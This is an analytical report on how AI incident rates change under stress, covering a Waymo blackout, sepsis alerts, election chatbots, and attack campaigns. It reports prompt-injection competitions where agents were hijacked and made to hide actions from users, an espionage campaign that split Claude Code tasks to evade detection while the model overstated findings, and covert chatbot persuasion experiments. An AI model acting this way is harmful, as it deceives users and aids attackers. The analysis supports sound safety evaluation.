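A crash rate does not count a stopped car that hits nothing, so it leaves out the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and the fire crew that had to move a robotaxi. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found the same combination of apparently safer driving and disrupted emergency responses. An evaluator who measured only crashes could have missed these disruptions even with data from every blackout of the past decade.

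The crash rate would also have barely changed if the blackout had made crashes more likely. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive about four million miles a week, or 190 miles per car per day. At that pace, the 829 cars in the affected area would have driven about 158,000 miles in a full day, and they must have driven less in eleven hours of gridlock. Over 158,000 miles, we would expect 0.11 injury crashes at the usual San Francisco rate, or 1.1 if the blackout had multiplied the risk by ten. One additional crash would raise the Bay Area rate, which covers 67 million miles, from 0.70 to 0.71 per million miles.

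The published figure gave no warning because it measured a different kind of failure, and because it averaged over so many miles under normal conditions that one bad day could hardly change it. A longer evaluation window would have made that day's effect even smaller.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. The company can now mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark traffic signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city when the company would have more capacity to respond.

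These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but the next two episodes had other causes. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis blocked traffic on November 18 because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

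Waymo had more warning of the flood. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* notes that the company had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service around 11 a.m. Taking cars off the road beforehand limits the number that can get stuck, whatever the cause, but it helps less in sudden events such as a substation fire or an earthquake.

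The blackout brings the total to three days of widely reported trouble in one city in eleven months, or about 1 per cent of days. If incidents occurred at seven times the normal rate on each of those days, the long-run average would be only about 5 per cent above the calm rate. The calm rate would then be nearly good enough for estimating the yearly total, but too low for a fire department planning for a crisis day.

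### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic put many predictive models under stress at once, because people suddenly behaved differently from those in the training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examines a model from Epic, a maker of medical records software. The model warns staff that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first weeks of the pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

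Hospitals were using the same model on a different mix of patients. They had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had a new disease that can cause sepsis or look like it.

A rise in alerts can come from more correct alerts, more false alarms, or both. Suppose the model used to raise 100 alerts a day, of which 30 were correct and 70 were false alarms, and it now raises 143. If 73 are now correct, there are still 70 false alarms, and a nurse can trust an alert more than before. If only 30 are correct, false alarms have risen to 113. Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis, so their result fits either case. But the model's output did change sharply, and staff had 43 per cent more alerts to deal with during an emergency.

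Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because the changed mix of patients was producing spurious alerts. They don't give error rates from before and during the pandemic, so this case doesn't provide a value for m either.

### Chatbots and fake videos in breaking news

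In a crisis, people ask chatbots about events before reporters have established what happened, when false accounts may be easier to find than true ones. A chatbot that searches the web can then repeat the false accounts.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (2025) examined about 130,000 posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, from the early days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked similar questions about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, Grok confirmed the damage in some answers and denied it in others, sometimes within the same minute. The lab did not measure, for comparison, how often Grok contradicted itself about videos in a quieter month.

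Errors are also common when there is no crisis. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists assess more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. This figure can't be used as Grok's error rate in calm periods, because the study tested other assistants and also counted faults such as poor sourcing.

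NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, did repeat the same kind of test. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. The test compared two years, not a calm period with a crisis, but the results suggest that a crisis could raise the error rate because chatbots that always answer will do so even when nobody yet knows the truth.

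For synthetic media, the available figures mostly measure reach. BBC Verify (2025) found that the three most-viewed fake videos of the June 2025 war had more than 100 million views between them. That count doesn't measure how many fakes people made, or what share of requests to image and video generators produced something harmful.

A better study would put matched questions to the same version of a chatbot in a calm week and in the first days of a crisis, and score the answers the same way. It would also need to record what was known at the time, since an answer that was reasonable on the first day can look wrong a week later.

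### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US military used Maven, Palantir's targeting system with AI features, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

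The cause of the strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the intelligence was out of date, the strike might have happened without any AI, although the pace may have left people less time to notice the mistake.

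We can't calculate an incident rate from this case. We can't divide one known mistaken strike by 1,000 targets, because it isn't clear how many targets the system proposed, how many of those were wrong, or whether the AI contributed to this error. We also have no rate from calm periods for comparison, since a military does not bomb targets in peacetime.

### What the cases share

In San Francisco, the people meant to catch the system's failures could not keep up when the failures multiplied. The hospitals' extra alerts put a similar load on nurses and doctors, though Wong and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed patients. Overloaded reviewers could also help explain Minab, but this is unproven. A risk estimate from a calm period reflects conditions in which people have time to catch failures, so it can be too low for a crisis even if the AI performs exactly as before.

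The systems also met conditions outside their ordinary experience. Waymo's cars could recognize dark signals and crossed thousands of them, but they had not previously sent so many requests for help at once. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, so a useful test has to reproduce the load on the whole fleet and its staff. The sepsis model received the same kinds of measurements as before, but from a different mix of patients, and Grok received questions about events that had no settled account.

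Finally, the failures were clustered. The 829 robotaxis shared software and remote staff, and the 24 hospitals shared a model. The 1,593 stops therefore provide a lot of evidence about one blackout but little about the next. Together they amount to a single observation of a large blackout, and Waymo has changed the system since then.

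## Do elections raise the rate of AI harm?

Elections happen on known dates, so evaluators can schedule measurements around them, unlike unpredictable events such as substation fires. However, they may not be measuring stress, because a campaign might increase only how much people use AI systems, not the failure rate or the harm per failure.

The answer also depends on which harm the evaluator counts. Suppose a candidate's supporters generate 1,000 fake photographs of ballot fraud. Almost nobody sees 900 of them, and the other 100 get five million views without changing a single vote. An evaluator who counted fakes or views would be alarmed, but would find no harm if they counted only changed votes. Wrong answers from chatbots about how to vote are a separate problem, since they can make a person lose their vote without changing anyone's opinion.

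### Fake media made and seen

The fact-checking site PolitiFact concluded after the 2024 US election that AI had played no outsized role in spreading misinformation. Many people had expected a flood of AI fakes, but PolitiFact concluded that bad actors had mostly kept to older methods, such as staged or mislabelled pictures. It also cited research in which AI-generated images spread less widely than ordinary memes.

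The tools could already make such fakes. In CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, researchers got popular image generators to produce election disinformation in 41 per cent of their attempts. OpenAI reported that in the month before the vote it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets. Without the figure for an ordinary month, we can't tell how many of those requests were due to the election.

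The evidence from 2025 is mostly anecdotal. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes an AI-generated image of fake Utah election results that someone posted before the polls closed. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign released an AI-made ad in which he drove a subway train and washed skyscraper windows. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) treats the ad as part of a wider change in which video generators stopped refusing to depict public figures. The ad was obviously artificial and showed only Cuomo, so a count that included it would measure AI use rather than harm.

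Ahead of the midterms of November 3, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI by May, 20 of which had first appeared since the start of April. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 by September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the October figures as 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle.

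The jump from $50,000 to $137 million is between two elections, so it reflects campaigns' growing use of AI and does not show whether elections differ from ordinary times. The rise during 2026 is also hard to interpret, because campaigns run more ads of every kind as a vote approaches. To get a rate, we would need the share of all political ads that used AI to deceive. Wesleyan's list includes ads that deceived nobody, and 48 per cent of the first 33 carried a notice that AI had helped make them. The project also found some of its ads by following news stories, which become more frequent near an election.

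Spending is a rough guide to how many people saw the ads. It grew by about 70 per cent between September and October, while the number of ads grew by a third, so viewing probably rose faster than production. The figures for social media posts are weaker. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by October 26, but some of those claims may not have involved AI.

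Repeated tests of image generators avoid some of these problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tried to get AI tools to make deceptive election content between February and August 2026, then reran its image prompts in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing fakes in the first round, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. By October, ChatGPT responded to the fraud prompts with cartoons. But Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), which covers the rerun of six generators, reports real improvement at only one company.

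As the vote approached, one company's safeguards got tighter and others got looser. Because the researchers sent the same prompts both times, this is good evidence about changes to the products but poor evidence about stress. A fixed set of prompts can't show whether real users ask for more fakes during a campaign or try harder to get round a refusal.

### Wrong answers about voting

Elections are difficult for chatbots because the facts change quickly. Clapman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* that after President Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, Grok told users that Vice President Harris could not take over the Democratic ticket. Earlier that year, election officials and researchers tested five language models, and PBS reported that the models were prone to directing voters to polling places that don't exist.

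States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a baseline outside a campaign. In September and October 2025, about a year before the midterms, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were. They asked again in January and February 2026, with more questions but fewer states. The share of answers with a factual error fell from 8.2 per cent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 per cent to zero for Google.

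Two later tests found many more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish.

| Test | Period | Sample | Answers with errors | Same questions at another time? |
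|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | 497 answers, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) | Yes, in the second round |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | 402 answers, three states | 0% | Only the three questions from the first round |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Election answers from a wider news test | Nearly 36% | None reported |
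| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 900 English answers on how to vote | 12% wrong or outdated | None reported |

The rise from 0 to 12 per cent can't be attributed to an approaching election, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and wrote more than half of their voting questions about each state's own procedures. They warn that their results reflect these higher-risk states, not the whole country. Accuracy also varied widely between chatbots. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 per cent of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

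States United found no wrong answers, but all 79 answers it collected through one of its Google accounts were bare lists of links, which contain no statements that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 answers with any text. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 323 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.9 per cent. States United also marked an answer as incomplete, not wrong, if it left out some of the candidates for an office.

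Those incomplete lists are the best sign that a campaign itself makes chatbots less reliable. In Arizona, where candidates were still entering the races, 78 per cent of answers about the candidates for attorney general left someone out, compared with 11 per cent in Michigan. Arizona's rate was seven times as high, but the percentages could come from as few as nine answers per state. Arizona also had more candidates for the AI to miss, so the late entries may explain only part of the difference.

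In NewsGuard's tests, by contrast, chatbots had a lower error rate in August 2024, a presidential election year, than in August 2025. But the chatbots stopped declining questions between the two tests, which could easily hide any effect of the campaign.

Political use of AI rises before an election. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) compares eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. The share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot that were about politics rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent in the first group and hardly changed in the second. Free Systems estimated that a primary raises this share by about 20 per cent, and expected the share to reach 0.7 per cent in November.

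If people asked a chatbot a fifth more political questions, it would give a fifth more wrong answers to them, even if its error rate on those questions stayed the same. A developer that tracked only the average error rate over all conversations might not notice. If the chatbot is wrong in 12 per cent of political conversations and 5 per cent of others, the average rises only from 5.03 to 5.05 per cent when politics grows from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of use. To detect the increase, an evaluator has to measure political conversations separately.

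### Changing people's minds

Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how easily AI can change opinions. In the first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss a policy by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared the changes with those in a control group that chatted about something neutral. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as the canvassers.

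The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its strength seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 without these limits and 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the second experiment, which tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters from three states their own chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive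 conversation on the same subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was probably real, but about a tenth the size of the open one.

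Lack of opportunity explains much of the gap. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. This was despite features the researchers added halfway through to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

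Timing may account for some of the rest, because persuasion fades, and Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by then. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But among people whose covert chatbot had an opening in the last 24 hours of Velez and colleagues' experiment, the effect was still less than a third of the open conversation's.

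The effect of chatbots on an election depends on the effect per person multiplied by the number of people reached. If 1 per cent of voters had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, average opinion would shift by 0.21 points. If a company's chatbot argued covertly with a quarter of all voters and moved them by 1 point, average opinion would shift by 0.25 points. The 0.25 figure is probably too high, because the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas many voters would already agree with a chatbot that pushed everybody towards the same side.

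A campaign could increase the number of open conversations. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) describes a use of chatbots much closer to the first experiment than to everyday chatting. Timing also matters because persuasion fades. Going by the follow-up figures, a conversation on the eve of the vote would have nearly seven times the effect of the same conversation the winter before. The harm per incident would then rise during a campaign even if the AI behaved as it does in quiet months.

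Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections than on basic income, which they chose because few people have firm views on it. The effects of rival campaigns' chatbots would partly cancel out. People may also seldom discuss elections with chatbots. The covert experiment ran in August and September 2026, during the midterm campaign, yet only about 0.7 per cent of the conversations concerned the midterms. Neither experiment repeated its test outside a campaign, so neither gives a ratio of stressed to calm rates.

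### Did the harms stay away, or did nobody see them?

After the midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed to move voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, but a single victory is weak evidence because he might have won by more without the fakes. Chatbots' handling of conspiracy theories is more reassuring. All six chatbots that the Brennan Center tested declined to endorse false claims about rigged elections, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that no model affirmed such claims more than 4 per cent of the time in English.

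Sceptics reply that researchers can count only the fakes they recognise. When the Brennan Center's staff asked chatbots whether AI-generated images were authentic, most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. A California law now requires AI companies to embed digital labels in the images they generate, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for them. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Real news outlets had published some of them before the company stopped the operation.

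Some harms also don't show up in election results. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's mistake is harmed whoever wins. None of the tests of answers about voting checked whether real voters acted on the answers they read.

The reassuring view is best supported for covert persuasion, where there is a large randomised experiment. The evidence is thinner for political ads. For voting information, researchers have measured the errors but not the harm they cause, so an absence of reported harm may only mean that nobody has looked for it.

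### How safeguards distort the comparison

AI companies add protections for elections, which makes the rate of harm during an election hard to compare with the rate at other times. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists several. Users who request images of election interference get a cartoon instead of a realistic picture, American users get voting information compiled with election officials, and political advertisers may not use the platform during the election cycle.

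Let m be the ratio of the stressed rate to the calm rate with ordinary safeguards, and g the share of failures that get past the extra ones. The ratio an evaluator observes during the election is then

$$m_{\text{observed}} = g \times m$$

For example, an image generator might produce 10 deceptive election images per million requests in an ordinary month. During a campaign, more people ask for such images, so the rate would rise to 40 per million without extra safeguards (m = 4). If extra safeguards let only a quarter of them through (g = 0.25), the evaluator counts 10 per million in both periods and wrongly concludes that elections make no difference.

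The observed rate of 10 is the right estimate for another election with the same safeguards. It is much too low for an election that the company hasn't prepared for, perhaps because the election was called at short notice or is in a smaller country. OpenAI provides voting information only for the United States, and live vote counts only for the United States and Brazil. The estimate would also be too low for the days after the vote if the company removed its safeguards while people were still disputing the count.

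Safeguards can improve one measure while making another worse. In early February 2026, partway through the States United study, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Such a list can't contain a wrong deadline, so the error rate falls to zero. But the share of Google's responses that mentioned a state's official election site also fell, from 56 per cent to zero, which an evaluator who recorded only errors would have missed.

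Comparing two elections doesn't solve the problem, because protections change between them. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Meta and X label some AI content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. A rise in visible fakes since 2024 could therefore come from better generators, weaker moderation or campaigns that are more willing to use fakes.

A developer can separate m from g by sending the same prompts to its system on the same day with the election safeguards on and off. It can run this test privately, so no voter has to go without protection. The developer would then use its logs to see how the mix of requests changes as the vote approaches. Where the law obliges platforms to protect elections, the rate with safeguards matters most, but a regulator still needs the rate without them to know how much difference they make.

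### What an election window would test

Tests during an election window would cover chatbots and AI search summaries that answer questions about voting, image, video and voice generators, and the chatbots that campaigns use to talk to voters. For each of these systems, a campaign changes what people ask, how many people ask, or how much a failure matters. The evaluator should also put the same questions to the same version of each system months before the window, update the answer key as the rules change, and count refusals as well as errors.

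American primaries would make the effect of elections on AI harm easier to estimate, because states hold them on different dates. An evaluator who followed ten primaries would have ten smaller elections to study in one year, instead of one election every two years, and could compare each state with others. The ten results would not be fully independent, since the same model serves every state.

The election window would be a poor test of whether a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one side, because the company could do so at any time. Velez and colleagues suggest regular outside audits that compare a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time.

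An election campaign hardly changes the streets, patients or software that robotaxis, sepsis alerts and coding agents deal with, so it would not test them under new conditions. If a rule required only data from "a period of stress", a robotaxi company could satisfy it by reporting its crash rate for the week of an election.

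## What do attack campaigns and sudden waves of misuse do to incident rates?

Unlike recessions or blackouts, attackers choose when to act, look for a system's weakest point and change their methods when a defence stops them. The stressed rate under attack therefore depends on how much effort they put in and what they know, as well as on the AI system itself. What they know can include the system's published failure rate.

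For failures that happen only under attack, the incident rate per conversation is

$$r = a \times p$$

where a is the share of conversations that contain an attack and p is the chance that an attack succeeds. In a quiet month, one conversation in 100,000 might contain an attack and 3 per cent of attacks might succeed, which makes 0.3 incidents per million conversations. In a campaign, attackers might reach one conversation in 1,000 with a method that works half the time. The rate is then 500 per million, more than 1,600 times as high. Attackers control a directly, and they can raise p by searching for a better method.

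Publishing AI agents' failure rates can also change the overall incident rate. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on each of two agents, one that fails in 0.5 per cent of attempts and one that fails in 8.5 per cent, causing 900 incidents in total. If the attackers then read those figures and all move to the weaker agent, the same number of attempts causes 1,700 incidents, although neither agent has changed.

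### What public competitions measure

The 0.5 and 8.5 per cent are real figures from a three-week competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. Each attacker controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to make the agent's reply hide the action from its user.

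The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much worse when scenarios are counted instead of attempts, because Opus failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the total depended largely on how long people kept trying. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 8.9 per cent of attempts when it used software tools and in 16.2 per cent when it operated a computer screen. An attacker who knew this could nearly double the overall rate of 8.5 per cent by choosing tasks that involve operating a screen. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't pick a target by its reputation, as real attackers can.

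Finding a working attack is much harder than repeating it. Attacks on Claude models succeeded in 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of attempts during the competition, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful ones, at least half worked again. One participant's group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A wave of misuse can therefore begin when one person finds a method and others copy it, and it can affect several companies' systems at once.

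*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations, a rate of 3.4 per cent. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. A selected set of strong attacks produced nearly all of these types on most models within ten queries. The overall rates in the two competitions are close, but the models and tasks differed, so this doesn't show that defences stayed the same.

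In ordinary use, developers report much lower failure rates. Anthropic's study of one week of Claude conversations found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them. The 3.2 per cent rate for attacks is 42 times as high, but this is not a stressed-to-calm ratio, because the two rates measure different kinds of failure and the lower one covers all conversations, not only attacks. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. A competition can help to estimate p but gives no information about a.

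### Per attempt, per attacker or per conversation

The same campaign can make the incident rate fall or rise, depending on the denominator. In an invented example, a developer tightens a chatbot's safeguards between two months, so each attempt is half as likely to succeed. In the second month there are ten times as many attackers, and each tries four times as often. Successful attacks fall by half per attempt, but they double per attacker and rise twentyfold in total.

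| | Quiet month | Campaign month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attackers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 200 |
| Successful attempts | 50 | 1,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1% | 0.5% |
| Attackers who succeed at least once | 39% | 63% |
| Incidents per million conversations | 5 | 100 |

A developer who published only the rate per attempt would report that risk had halved in a month when incidents rose twentyfold. The rate per attempt is still the right one for checking whether the new safeguards work. The rate per attacker is more useful to someone worried about one determined group. A through-the-cycle estimate should average the rate per conversation over calm and stressed periods, because that rate reflects both how often attacks happen and how often they succeed.

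The 39 and 63 per cent figures are based on the unlikely assumptions that all attackers are equally skilled and that their attempts are independent. In the 2026 competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If skill varies that much, fewer attackers succeed than if all were equally skilled, but those who succeed do so many times.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

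In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

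If "a handful" means five, the group got into one target in six. The operation's share of all requests would be much smaller. Anthropic didn't say how many requests the group made, but even a million would be only 0.1 per cent of the traffic on a service that handled a billion in the same period.

A count of campaigns over the preceding quarter would have included at least one, a smaller operation that Anthropic had identified in June, in which people directed the intrusions much more closely. It was evidence that criminals were using Claude to break into networks, but not that an agent would soon do most of the work of an intrusion.

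A count of harmful requests might have stayed close to zero even after the September operation began, because the group split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so part of the operation may fall within the quarter that seemed calm. A bank can see when a borrower stops paying, but attackers try to stay hidden, so a campaign can raise the incident rate while lowering the share of incidents that anyone records.

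Claude's errors limited the damage. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes for ordinary users, but it would also have been more useful to the attackers. The failure rate in calm periods can therefore fall while the harm per attack rises.

### The Grok image wave

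Users needed no skill to create the wave of sexualised images on X. xAI, which owns X and makes Grok, introduced image editing in December 2025. On December 31 its owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and classed 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. This implies about 3 million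 sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children.

Data from the preceding months showed little sign of this. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 English-language interactions on X from mid-August to mid-November 2025 and found that only 0.1 per cent of Grok's posts contained an image or other media. Even if every one of those had been a sexualised picture, the rate would have been about 1 per 1,000 replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classed 0.4 per cent of 169,137 prompts from March to May 2025 as harassment, a category that covered insults as well as requests for degrading pictures.

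Grok was probably already posting more images than usual in the nine days before Musk's post. In the autumn, it posted about 13,000 replies an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them had images, that is roughly 2,800 images in nine days, and the count for the nine days in late December was more than 100 times higher. The comparison is rough, because it applies a share from English posts to all languages and assumes that Grok was equally busy in both periods. Still, it suggests that the new editing feature had started the rise before Musk's post. If so, the fourteenfold figure understates the change since the autumn.

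Measurements from early in the wave were also far too low to predict what followed. Indicator, a news site, reported that the detection company Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over the 11 days. Part of the gap arises because Copyleaks counted only the images in the stream it was watching.

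A count of events would not have shown how many images Grok generated. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry in its incident monitor, so about 3 million images count as one incident. Someone testing what Grok would produce might have identified the risk beforehand. TechSpot notes that xAI had added a mode for sexual content in August 2025.

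Whether this was a stress regime depends on the denominator. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them. Others measured 41 and 65 per cent at the height of the wave. None of these samples predates the rise, but if about half of Grok's images had always been sexualised, the rate per image hardly changed, and an analyst who divided by images would conclude that only exposure had grown. Dividing by all of Grok's replies shows a steep rise in the rate. This is the better choice because the surge in image requests was itself largely the misuse.

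### When the old average no longer applies

X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 and barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing on January 14. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app or website.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined the misuse that remained. From February 19 to March 27 they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which it made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05 per cent), a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Leaving out 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture gives 2.94 per cent. The daily share was usually in the low single digits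 and peaked just above 6 per cent, and cases appeared throughout the period.

The drop from 41 or 65 per cent to 3 per cent is partly due to different definitions. Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests about real people, while the earlier studies counted sexualised images of any origin. Some of the drop is probably real, because Grok was now ignoring many requests. But Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they could not tell whether the rate had risen or fallen. It is also unknown whether the new rate is higher than in autumn 2025.

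The misuse rate in their data also depends on the denominator. The 1,526 cases make up 0.07 per cent of all the conversations collected and 3.05 per cent of the analysed image conversations, and they came from 4.2 per cent of the users who asked for images. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases, so banning them would cut the rate per conversation by about a fifth if nobody took their place, but would barely change the share of users who misuse Grok.

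People who lose one tool or meeting place may also move to another. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against deepfake pornography in April 2025 and a major deepfake site closed a week later. They used each forum's sections on other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Activity rose above that estimate on all three forums and stayed up. On one forum the rise began before the bill passed, so the closure can't be the whole explanation.

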